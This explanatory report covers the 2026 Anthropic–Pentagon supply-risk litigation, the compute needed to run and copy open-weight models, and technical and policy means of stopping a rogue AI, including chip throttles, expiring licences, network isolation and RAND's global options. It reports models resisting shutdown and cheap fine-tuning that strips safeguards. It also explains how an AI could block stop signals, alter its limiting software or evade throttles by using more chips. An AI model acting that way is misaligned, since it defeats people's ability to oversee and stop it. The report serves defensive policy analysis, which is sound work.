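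Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Hegseth also barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even for work unrelated to the military.

The Pentagon gave its reasons in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, an under secretary. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, and he objected that the company wanted a role in approving operations. He later explained that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits.

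Michael's other example was an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

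The complaint about the demand for a phone call is the more serious of the two, because a commander in the middle of an attack can't reasonably wait for a software company to discuss an exception. But even if Anthropic had refused the exception, it couldn't have switched Claude off.

MLex's *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude* reports Anthropic's argument in court that once Claude is running on the Pentagon's systems, the model doesn't change, and Anthropic can't alter it, shut it down or read the prompts. Anthropic also said it can't update Claude like ordinary software. It has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving it for use. Judge Lin found that the government hadn't rebutted this evidence. The government eventually stopped relying on the claim that Anthropic had a backdoor, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than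 any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect.

### The August ruling for Anthropic

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, which sent the dispute to two courts. The first law, from 2010, lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from national security systems because "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert those systems.

On 27 August Lin ruled that Anthropic didn't fit this definition. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising its views on military AI, and had denied it a proper chance to respond before acting. The government's own behaviour weakened its case. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about their draft contract, "I think we are very close here." Federal agencies later discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos. Lin doubted they would have done so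 if they believed Anthropic was a saboteur.

Lin said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), she also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects that the decision underestimates the uncertainty a military faces when the supplier of a critical AI system reserves control over lawful uses. Thayer works at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, and supported the government in the second case. The objection is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another supplier, which Lin had already accepted it could do. But the objection doesn't explain why contractors should have to stop using Claude for work unrelated to the military.

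### The September ruling for the Pentagon

The second law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to deny or disrupt its function. Congress assigned challenges under this law to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The trade group CCIA, which had supported Anthropic in court, explains the majority's reading of the law in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow something. A supplier can do either without bad intentions. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority,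 accepted that Anthropic's motives were noble but held that they made no legal difference.

The majority answered Anthropic's argument about the missing switch by noting that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version. The Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", so it will need new versions, which only Anthropic can make. Anthropic could therefore deny the Pentagon a function by training the next Claude to refuse it, without touching the copy already in use. Katsas also said an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail.

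The court found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not in retaliation for its support for AI regulation. It held that the Pentagon could lawfully act first and hear Anthropic afterwards because it needed to move quickly. It also accepted that Hegseth could cut ties with Anthropic entirely instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She concluded that Congress had meant subversive and deceptive acts, because the law's other verbs include "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". But Anthropic had openly written its limits into a contract. She warned that, under the majority's reading, any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. At the hearing in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles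 down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower 2010 definition. Her ruling therefore lifted one designation while the other stayed in force. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (2026) predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

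### Updates as leverage

The majority was right that a supplier can have power over a customer even without a remote switch. The supplier decides what to train into the next version, when to release it and whether to sell it to this customer. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) explains that the Pentagon needs AI systems it can have modified and upgraded. Like an F-35's mission data, a model can become less useful as the enemy changes equipment and tactics, even though it doesn't wear out like a spare part.

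This dependence can arise by accident, as it did at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. In 2025 the CDC was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts because of limits designed for the general public. The agency could not do some of its work and needed help from its supplier, Anthropic, which worked with the government and other companies to fix the problem. Nothing in the court record suggests that the CDC suspected malice.

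This kind of leverage works slowly. Suppose a supplier releases a new version every six months and stops selling to the military. The military can keep the version it has, so it loses nothing on the first day, but after 18 months it is three versions behind. That may not matter if it uses the model to summarise reports, but it would matter much more if it used the model to find flaws in an enemy's software while the enemy's own models kept improving.

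The military can also test a new version before switching to it, which makes a sudden failure during an operation less likely than Katsas's warning suggests. If a new version of Claude refused to plan air strikes, for example, testers should notice, and the Pentagon could keep the old one while it looked for another supplier.

Testing is less reliable for rare failures. If a model wrongly refuses one request in 10,000, a test with 1,000 typical prompts has about a 90 percent chance of finding no wrongful refusals. The Pentagon would need about 30,000 prompts for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. Judge Neomi Rao, who joined Katsas in the majority, called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But every leading AI model is a black box in this sense, so this is a weak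 reason to exclude only Anthropic.

OpenAI's arrangement gives the supplier a faster form of control. A classifier sits between the user and the model, so OpenAI could start blocking a kind of request without training a new model. On the majority's broad reading, a company that runs such software could also "manipulate" a product to "deny" a function. If the Pentagon's main worry had been a supplier's technical ability to interfere, it should have worried more about OpenAI than Anthropic. But the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's safeguards along with OpenAI's agreement to "all lawful purposes", which suggests that the dispute with Anthropic was mostly about who decides which uses are acceptable.

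The Pentagon has a reasonable case for contracts that allow "all lawful uses" of AI. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and a supplier that can forbid autonomous weapons could later forbid a use with more public support. But that phrase is a weak limit where the law doesn't cover a use, and much of the American policy on autonomous weapons is a directive that the Pentagon can rewrite itself.

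### How a government can remove its supplier

Civilian agencies dropped Claude quickly after Trump's order. The Office of Personnel Management, which handles the government's human resources, blocked access immediately, and the Treasury removed Anthropic's models within about a week. The Pentagon evidently depended on Claude too much to drop it that quickly. It gave itself up to 180 days, and Hegseth said Anthropic would have to keep providing its services during the changeover.

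Anthropic still had little bargaining power, because it controlled only one of several suitable models. A ban on autonomous weapons would be harder for the Pentagon to avoid if every leading developer insisted on it. OpenAI had just given the Pentagon an alternative to Anthropic, although it says it asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to all AI companies and told the government that Anthropic shouldn't be designated a risk.

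Even if suppliers united, their customer could use the law against them. Hegseth had threatened to force Anthropic to supply Claude on his terms, an option ordinary customers don't have. The courts offer some protection, but it may come late. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, partly because it saw the harm as a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company.

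That financial risk could discourage other suppliers from setting limits. Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million, while the company says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, at least ten times the agreement's maximum value.

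## Copied models, small clusters and falling compute needs

A government that controls the supply of AI chips can stop most people from training a large model, but it has much less power to stop them from running one. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) writes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but can then run on a single cluster of a few chips. Someone who needs 50,000 chips is easy to notice and has few suppliers to choose from, but eight chips fit in an ordinary server room.

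The main legal thresholds also focus on training. Ansari found that the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 calculations, a revoked American order and emerging British rules are all based on the compute used to train a model and attach no duties to running it.

### What it takes to run Kimi K3

Kimi K3 is one of the most capable open-weight models. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released it in July 2026. Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*, its page on the main website for sharing AI models, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, which the model stores mostly as 4-bit numbers. A byte is 8 bits, so the parameters need about

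2.8 × 10^12 × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 × 10^12 bytes, or 1.4 terabytes.

The published files take up slightly more, 1.56 terabytes, according to the cloud company Spheron. Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion parameters to produce each fragment of text. This reduces the calculation needed but not the memory, because the next fragment may need different parameters.

An Nvidia B300 has 288 gigabytes of memory, so six could hold the model's files. The model also needs working memory for the text it is processing. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), by the developers of vLLM, a popular program for running models, recommends eight B300s. These come in a single server, where the model "can barely fit". Eight of the earlier B200s have at most 1.54 terabytes in total, just too little for the files, and vLLM gives a minimum of 16. The files alone would fill 20 H100s, which have 80 gigabytes each.

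These are small numbers of chips for an export-control agency to find. Chinese universities and institutes bought 56 restricted chips in about six months, which would be enough to run Kimi K3 if each chip had as much memory as an H100.

### Copies that nobody can recall

Kimi K3's files fit on one large hard drive. Anybody can copy them in about three and a half hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. Moonshot AI can stop serving the model from its own computers, but it can't take back the copies others have downloaded.

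Keeping a model private doesn't fully solve the problem. Barnett points out that ordinary training already spreads many copies of a model over many chips, and that developers save numerous versions during it. If a government ordered a developer to delete a model, nobody could reliably prove to another country that every copy was gone. Barnett therefore wants governments to prevent dangerous models from being trained. Containing one afterwards would mean monitoring every cluster big enough to run it.

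Most decision-point oversight also doesn't work on a downloaded model. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but further training can cheaply remove these refusals. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment that weakened the safeguards of an OpenAI model with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. The researchers did this through OpenAI's own service, where the company could watch for such attempts. On a private server, only the owner would see them. The owner can also leave out any classifier that checks requests from outside the model.

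### A stock that becomes more useful

An embargoed aircraft fleet shrinks, and nobody can download a better F-14. The owner of an embargoed stock of chips can download better models and software. The stock model described earlier needs another term to account for this:

effective capability = C(t)e^(gt)

A stock of C0 chips loses chips at a yearly rate λ, while better algorithms increase what each chip can do at a yearly rate g. Without smuggling, the stock left after t years is C(t) = C0e^(−λt), so effective capability is C0e^((g−λ)t), which rises whenever g is larger than λ.

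If algorithms improve threefold a year, g is about 1.1 (the natural logarithm of 3). If 10 percent of chips are lost each year, λ is 0.1 and g − λ is about 1.0. After a year, the frozen stock can do e^1.0, or about 2.7, times as much work as on the day of the cut-off, even though about a tenth of the chips have been lost.

The assumed 10 percent is close to the 9 percent Meta measured on its own hardware. The table shows the result for that rate, for the older Titan supercomputer and for the highest of IBM's figures, 5 percent a month. Each entry is the stock's effective capability after one year, as a multiple of its starting capability.

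| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Titan (λ = 0.035) | Meta (λ = 0.09) | IBM (λ = 0.62) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, as with aircraft | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.54 |
| 1.6-fold | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.86 |
| 3-fold | 2.9 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 10-fold | 9.7 | 9.1 | 5.4 |
| 60-fold | 58 | 55 | 32 |

Capability falls only if there is no algorithmic progress, or if slow progress coincides with IBM's high loss rate, which assumes no repairs. Otherwise the failure rate matters much less than the rate of algorithmic progress, and researchers' estimates of that rate differ by a factor of almost 40.

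### How fast algorithms improve

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of algorithmic progress that are close to threefold a year. Epoch AI found that the training compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which is 2.8-fold a year. Anthropic's Dario Amodei guessed about fourfold in 2025. *The Price of Progress* (2025) arrived at threefold, but it studied the cost of running models, not training them, so the agreement may be partly a coincidence.

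The sixtyfold estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. For each level of capability, it tracks the least training compute any model had used to reach that level and measures how quickly this minimum fell. The rates differ between levels, and the estimate is an average of them with subjective weights. It implies that the compute needed to catch up with an existing model halves every two months. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a less definite estimate, that the compute needed falls severalfold each year, possibly tenfold or more.

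At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds progress of about 1.6-fold a year when model size and the amount of data stay the same.

Estimates of how fast compute needs are falling can depend heavily on which models are compared. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 calculations to train. It scored 148 on Epoch AI's index of overall capability. xAI's Grok 4 had scored 147 half a year earlier with perhaps 5 × 10^26 calculations, or 86 times as many. But the figure for Grok 4 is speculative and xAI may have used its chips inefficiently, so this comparison may overstate progress. GPT-4, from March 2023, used less than four times as much compute as Kimi K2.5, but it scored only 126.

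Fixed limits on compute would weaken even if progress were slower. Kimi K2.5 is far more capable than GPT-4, but unlike GPT-4, it was trained with less compute than the EU's threshold. A Chinese company that rented 760 H100s abroad, about the most that the November 2026 rule allows without a licence, could match Kimi K2.5's training compute in a little over seven months at 40 percent utilisation. Experiments and failed runs would take more time.

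### What a frozen stock would really gain

The formula assumes that the user keeps getting better algorithms whatever happens to their chips. This is reasonable if one country is cut off while the rest of the world carries on. When Kimi K3 came out, for example, vLLM's developers added support for a small helper model that drafts several fragments of text ahead for the main model to check. On the same 16 chips, it raised the speed for a single user from 118 fragments a second to 370. The owner of an embargoed server could download it for free, but it wouldn't improve the model's answers or necessarily increase the server's total output.

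Withholding software updates would do little to prevent such gains. The ready-made version of vLLM for Kimi K3 needs a recent Nvidia driver, but vLLM's *Kimi K3* explains how people with an older driver can build vLLM themselves.

The assumption is weaker if governments freeze everybody's chips, because researchers need compute to test new ideas. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses evidence that much of past progress came from algorithms whose advantage grows with compute, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If total compute had stayed the same, the measured gains would have been much smaller. Someone training new models on a frozen stock of chips should therefore expect something closer to Gundlach's 1.6-fold than to threefold. But someone who downloads models others trained on growing clusters still benefits from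 that growth.

Prices are a poor guide to g because they fall partly through newer chips and lower company margins, neither of which helps the owner of an old chip. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Gomes cites earlier Epoch AI figures that range from 9-fold to 900-fold, depending on the task. *The Price of Progress* found that prices fell five- to tenfold a year. Its threefold figure covers only open models, to reduce the effect of competition, and allows for cheaper hardware.

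A frozen stock of chips can become more capable through better algorithms and still fall behind, if everyone has those algorithms and other countries keep adding chips. Epoch AI's *Publications* page reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If growth continues at that rate, a country that has 10 percent of the world's AI computing power when its supply stops, and loses chips at Meta's rate, will have about 3.5 percent after one year and 1.2 percent after two.

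A cut-off can therefore hold back a rival at the frontier, but it is much less useful against a fixed capability, such as finding security flaws in old software that nobody will update. If that takes 40 chips today and algorithms improve threefold a year, it will take 13 in a year and four or five the year after.

### How far behind open-weight models are

The danger from the chips in a private server is limited by the models available to run on them. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), Hugging Face's autumn report, *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Reynolds, 2026), found that leading open models reached similar scores on some benchmarks two to five months after the best closed ones. On Epoch AI's overall index, the average gap since January 2026 is four months.

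Other tests show a larger gap. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public questions and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare for public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private results are probably more reliable.

Cyber capabilities matter most here, because a small group could do real damage with them. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the best open model it had tested, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, trailed the frontier by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

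A company that restricts access to a dangerous new cyber capability can therefore expect to delay its spread by about half a year. That could be enough time for software makers to fix the flaws the model finds, if they start immediately. The delay helps little against dangers that have no similar fix.

Published models remain usable indefinitely, but governments could try to stop new releases. They would need to cooperate, because the companies that publish weights are in different countries. Moonshot AI and Z.ai are subject to the Chinese government, and the American companies OpenAI and Google have published weights too. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French company Mistral released a model of that size in October. If all these companies stopped, people could still run the models they already had, but those models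 would fall further behind the frontier.

### Training across separate sites

In distributed training, sites work alone for longer before combining their results, so they can use slower connections. This could let a developer spread one large run over several small clusters, none of which would attract attention.

Barnett notes that both frontier companies and smaller groups keep publishing more efficient methods. He says further advances could make it possible to train a dangerous model across small, unmonitored clusters, but he does not suggest that anyone has done so. Distributed training spreads the chips across more locations without reducing the number needed, so a developer would still have to acquire thousands of them.

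Training that works over slow connections would weaken the proposal to give small groups of chips only slow connections to the outside. Barnett suggests several responses. Governments could limit the total memory of unmonitored clusters or lower the size at which monitoring begins, though inspectors would then have more sites to visit. They could also ask internet providers to look for suspicious transfers, which a competent opponent might disguise, or leave the search to intelligence agencies.

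Algorithmic progress is harder to counter because it reduces the number of chips needed. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips to train today and inspectors ignore groups of 128 or fewer. If the required compute falls threefold a year, then after about four years a group of 128 could train the model in the same time. At sixtyfold a year the wait would be just over one year, and at 1.6-fold about nine. These figures assume current rates continue for much longer than anyone can reliably predict, but they show why Barnett wants any limit on training to come with restrictions on research.

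### What still needs a large data centre

Eight chips can run Kimi K3, but not for many people at once. Its developer, Moonshot AI, recommends 64 or more accelerators, according to Spheron, and vLLM advises using several servers for "real production traffic". *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* says Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions because it lacked compute.

One of vLLM's tested configurations handles 48 requests at once on 16 AMD chips. At that rate, 100,000 copies of an AI agent working at once would need about 33,000 chips. Anyone who wanted AI to do the work of a large company, censor a country's internet traffic or run a big AI research programme would need a data centre of that size. Governments can find such buildings, and cloud companies can cut off customers who rent space in them. Gomes cites figures showing that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's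 GPU cluster performance.

But 48 simultaneous agents could be plenty for a criminal gang or a small intelligence unit. The same chips will also run more agents as software improves. Controls on large data centres therefore limit how widely somebody can use a model, but don't affect most small uses.

The most capable systems are also likely to stay in large data centres for now. Training them takes huge clusters, and their owners don't publish the weights. Even the best open models are growing. Kimi K3 has nearly three times as many parameters as its predecessor. The hardware needed for the best available model isn't shrinking, even though any given capability needs less over time.

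### Which losses governments could reverse

Barnett lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development, and rates how easily they could undo each one.

| | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | Owners defeating the monitoring of their chips |
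| Limits on training | Algorithmic progress; new methods, including longer reasoning by finished models | Distributed training; failed restrictions on research | |
| Dangerous models | Developing one; releasing one; releasing one that can operate without people | | |
| Politics | | Society's dependence on AI; geopolitical changes | AI companies' influence; states refusing inspection; weak enforcement |

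The ratings are one researcher's judgement. The five losses rated nearly irreversible all involve knowledge or models, which people can copy. Governments could in principle find and collect stray chips, by contrast, though at great expense.

Barnett wants governments to act early because nobody knows in advance how many untracked chips or how much algorithmic progress would be too much. This argument is sensible for cheap measures, such as recording who owns chips, but weaker for expensive ones, because the same uncertainty would justify almost any restriction at any time.

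The drawbacks of one of Barnett's recommendations fall mainly on other countries. He suggests limiting direct chip sales to small buyers and encouraging them to rent from the cloud, which would keep chips in a few large data centres. Gomes warns that this leaves most of the world dependent on a few foreign companies, citing a 2024 count that found public cloud sites with GPUs in only 30 countries. In his view, restricting open-weight models without offering an alternative drives users to places with even less supervision. He would let the models circulate and build safeguards into the chips, but those safeguards would take years to cover the hardware already in use.

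Some customers would resist renting from a cloud company because it could cut them off or read their files. The International Criminal Court, for example, could avoid both risks by searching its evidence with a copy of Kimi K3, a model only months behind the frontier, on a single server of its own. An army could buy the same kind of server to avoid oversight.

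## Stopping a running AI system from outside

Export licences and customer checks restrain the people who use AI, but people may sometimes need to stop the AI system itself, for example if an agent ignores its instructions and starts copying itself to other computers. They can't count on its cooperation. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) cites tests in which leading models tried to prevent their own shutdown. An agent with broad access to a computer may also be able to change the software meant to limit it, so people need a way to stop it that doesn't depend on anything it controls.

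*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) recommends automatic circuit breakers for accidents and increasingly strong measures against a system that actively resists. Five such measures are available or proposed.

| Measure | Who acts | Time to effect | What else stops | Copies elsewhere | Available now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke accounts | Cloud company or AI developer | Minutes | The customer's other work | Keep running | Yes |
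| Isolate the network | Cloud company or data centre operator | Seconds to minutes | Every service that needs the connection | Keep running, but lose contact with this copy | Yes |
| Slow the chips | Whoever can send the signal | Under a millisecond after the signal arrives | Other AI work on those chips slows sharply | Run at full speed on chips without the feature | No, only simulated |
| Let hardware licences expire | The licensing authority | When the current licence runs out | Nearly all work on those chips | Keep running on chips that need no licence | No |
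| Cut the power | Data centre staff or power companies | Seconds to days, depending on backup power | Everything in the building | Keep running | Yes |

Ansari rates account suspension as deployable now and rates off-switches and expiring licences as needing research and development, meaning they are technically plausible but have no working prototype.

### Accounts and network connections

A cloud company has to suspend an account from its own management system, because an agent with administrator rights on the rented machines could interfere with commands sent to them. The agent may also hold passwords for email, payment services or a second cloud company. The first company can't revoke those, so whoever deployed the agent needs a list of every account it can use, though the list won't include accounts the agent has opened by itself.

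Disconnecting the machines from the network stops the AI from acting elsewhere, but the program keeps running on the isolated machines, which can help investigators examine what it was doing. Disconnection may also cut off other customers on the same connection and the engineers who manage the site remotely, so somebody has to be there in person.

The disconnection has to be fast. Copying Kimi K3's files takes about three and a half hours at one gigabit per second, but would take only about two minutes at 100 gigabits per second. A committee that needed an hour to decide would be too late, unless the data centre had already limited outgoing traffic to one gigabit per second. That limit would suit a service that mostly sends text, but not one that produces video for millions of people.

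### Slowing the chips

Ma, Forzani and two colleagues at Princeton University propose building throttles into AI chips. A throttle would slow an AI system without switching it off, which could be useful when operators suspect something is wrong but aren't sure. Cutting a chip's performance by 80 percent, for example, would stretch a one-hour task to five hours and give investigators more time.

The throttles act on the chip's memory, because an AI model spends much of its time moving data. A language model first reads the user's request and then writes the answer one fragment at a time. While reading, it uses the same data repeatedly and benefits from keeping that data in the L2 cache, a fast memory on the chip. While writing, it does little calculation on each piece of data, so any delay in fetching the next piece slows it down.

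The researchers tested four throttles in a simulator. The table shows how much performance fell when they cut a resource to one-eighth of its normal level or made the delay eight times as long. The last column gives the number of flip-flops (one-bit storage cells) each throttle would add to the chip.

| Throttle | Loss while reading | Loss while writing | Added flip-flops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use less of the L2 cache | 80% | 3% | 5,120 |
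| Delay requests to the L2 cache | 3% | 80% | 10,680 |
| Limit how often the L2 cache responds | 66% | 19% | 10,400 |
| Limit access to the processor cores' shared memory | 63% | 17% | None |

The overhead is tiny on a chip with tens of billions of transistors, but the operator has to choose the right throttle. Suppose an AI system spends one second reading a prompt and nine seconds writing the answer. Delaying requests to the cache would increase the total from 10 seconds to about 46. Shrinking the cache would increase it to only about 14, because a smaller cache barely slows writing.

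In the simulated reading phase, performance settled at its new level within 5,000 to 80,000 ticks of the chip's clock. At the simulated chip's speed of 1,410 million ticks per second, even 80,000 ticks take only about 57 microseconds. (The paper gives roughly 50 milliseconds, which appears to be a slip.)

The throttles also slowed six ordinary programs, including scientific and graphics software, but far less than they slowed the language model, except for one program that relies heavily on shared memory. A data centre could therefore use the throttles to restrain an AI system and still run much of its other work. Switching off some processor cores instead slowed nearly everything.

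These results come from a simulation of Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020. The researchers expect newer chips to respond similarly, but nobody has built the throttles into one. By Ansari's definition, the proposal would still need research and development. Even a finished design would not affect the millions of chips already in use.

The proposal assumes that neither the AI nor a human attacker can alter the hardware on the chip. This assumption is reasonable for an AI that can only change software, but less so for a government with a chip laboratory. The researchers don't specify how to detect that an AI system needs slowing. They suggest that a trusted authority could send a signed signal, which the chip would check before acting. The signature would prevent forgery, but an AI that controlled the network could still block the signal.

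An AI system could also make up for slower chips by using more of them. With an 80 percent cut in speed, five throttled chips do the work of one normal chip, so the authority would have to throttle every chip the system could reach.

### Licences that expire

A chip with an expiring licence works only while it holds a valid, digitally signed permission. If nobody renews the permission, the chip slows down or stops without needing a stop signal. An AI system that blocked the chip's messages would therefore hasten its own shutdown.

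Ansari describes a design by the researcher James Petrie that would spread thousands of small security blocks across a chip. Each would control a piece of circuitry the chip needs and shut it off when its allowance of computation ran out. A block takes about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an H100. Using so many blocks makes the system hard to remove but leaves each one physically exposed. A rival design puts the checks in one processor inside a sealed case, which is easier to protect but creates a single point of failure.

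Some of the parts needed to lock an AI chip from outside already exist. The H100 can check that its built-in software is genuine and prove its identity to another computer. Intel has sold processors with features that customers pay to unlock. Neither technology has to withstand a government that owns the chip and wants to defeat the lock.

A shorter licence lets an authority stop a chip sooner but makes the chip more vulnerable to failures of the renewal service. With a 30-day licence, an authority that decided to stop a chip would wait 15 days on average. With a one-hour licence, it would wait at most an hour, but a two-hour failure of the renewal service would stop every chip that depended on it.

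Some proposals would reduce an unlicensed chip to 1 percent of its normal performance instead of stopping it. This would make training a large model impractical, but it might not stop people from using one that is already trained. Kimi K3 has produced 370 tokens (fragments of text) a second for a single user on 16 chips. If its speed fell in proportion, it would still produce three or four tokens a second, about as fast as a person speaks.

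### Who could abuse remote disabling

Any mechanism that lets an authority disable chips remotely also creates a target for attackers. If the chips obey a shutdown command, someone who steals the signing key could switch off computers in hospitals and banks. If the chips need licence renewals to keep running, a thief could use the key to keep forbidden chips running. An attacker without the key could still cause a shutdown by blocking the renewal service until the licences expire, which is easier when licences are short.

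Ansari considers the political objection more serious than the technical ones. A country that can disable other countries' chips has power over their companies, public services and armies. When Europeans worried about an F-35 "kill switch", the Pentagon could reply that there was none. A chip exporter couldn't say that about chips it had designed to stop without its permission. Buyers would have a strong reason to choose Huawei's chips, even if they were slower, or to keep using their old ones.

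Several governments could share the authority, and the voting rule would determine how many of them it takes to shut down the chips. If five governments jointly renew the licences and all five must sign, any one of them can shut down everybody's chips by refusing. If only three must sign, a shutdown takes three refusals, which makes abuse harder but also prevents two governments from acting alone in a real emergency. According to Ansari, researchers have outlined ways to share this authority but haven't designed any in detail.

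A country could avoid much of this problem by keeping the keys for chips on its own territory. It could then stop an AI system in its own data centres without giving a foreign exporter the same power. This would not help if the country's own government were misusing the system.

### Cutting the power

Cutting the power doesn't require a new kind of chip, but disconnecting a data centre from the grid may not shut it down. Practical Engineering (2022) explains that most telecommunications facilities have batteries that last four to eight hours, and that data centres often have their own generators. A grid operator acting alone could not shut down the Abilene data centre, which burns gas on site. Staff would have to disconnect the equipment inside the building or stop every source of power.

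Suddenly cutting a data centre's power can also affect people far away. 404 Media's *Data Centers Are Easy to Build* reports that one data centre disconnected from PJM, a grid that serves 67 million people, making lights flicker from Washington to Chicago. Shutting the site down in stages would disturb the grid less but give the AI more time to act. Operators could avoid this problem by isolating the network first and then lowering the power gradually.

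A power cut leaves the model's files on the drives, so the system can start again when the power returns. It also doesn't affect copies in other buildings, so the operator has to know where those copies are.

### RAND's options against an AI that has spread worldwide

The hardest case is an AI that has copied itself around the world and threatens a catastrophe. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the American research organisation RAND, examines three measures that the United States might be able to take quickly and on its own. It leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre.

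One option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, each producing an electromagnetic pulse that could damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that strong coverage of the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. Even then, many data centres might survive, because a windowless building with metal walls would weaken the pulse about tenfold. The power grid would probably suffer more, and people might need it to fight the AI. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a war.

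The United States could instead try to shut down the internet. Vermeer considers three ways to do this:

- Large networks tell one another how to route traffic. If all the biggest ones withdrew their routes together, most of the internet would become unreachable, but many of their owners are outside the United States.
- Twelve organisations run the root servers of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. Without those servers, most lookups would probably fail after about a day. An AI could avoid the problem by storing the numerical addresses.
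- Governments could physically disconnect the places where networks meet. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest and key groups of undersea cables could disrupt most traffic, but more than 1,000 exchange points, private cables and satellites would offer other routes.

Shutting down the internet would also disrupt hospitals, banks and emergency services, and at best it would keep the AI from spreading or coordinating. People would still have to remove each copy, without the internet to help them organise.

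The third option is to release other AI programs, either to use up the computing power the rogue AI needs or to hunt it down. Vermeer thinks this is more likely to work than the other options, but it is also the most speculative. A program strong enough to win might need so much independence that people could lose control of it too. But its owners could give it whole data centres, an advantage over a rogue AI that had to steal computing power.

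Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable and that governments should concentrate on prevention and joint planning. Joint planning matters because local measures taken in many countries at once could achieve more than the United States could alone. Governments would also need to work out who or what was behind an attack. This was a central problem in an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, in which participants played senior US officials responding to a cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

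The most capable systems still need large data centres, so a rogue copy would have few places to run undetected. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, notes that this dependence would shrink if capable AI needed fewer resources.

### How long AI would keep running without people

AI also depends on people to repair the equipment it runs on. *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a Scientific American article by a RAND scientist, lists four capabilities an AI would need to cause human extinction, including the ability to keep operating without human support.

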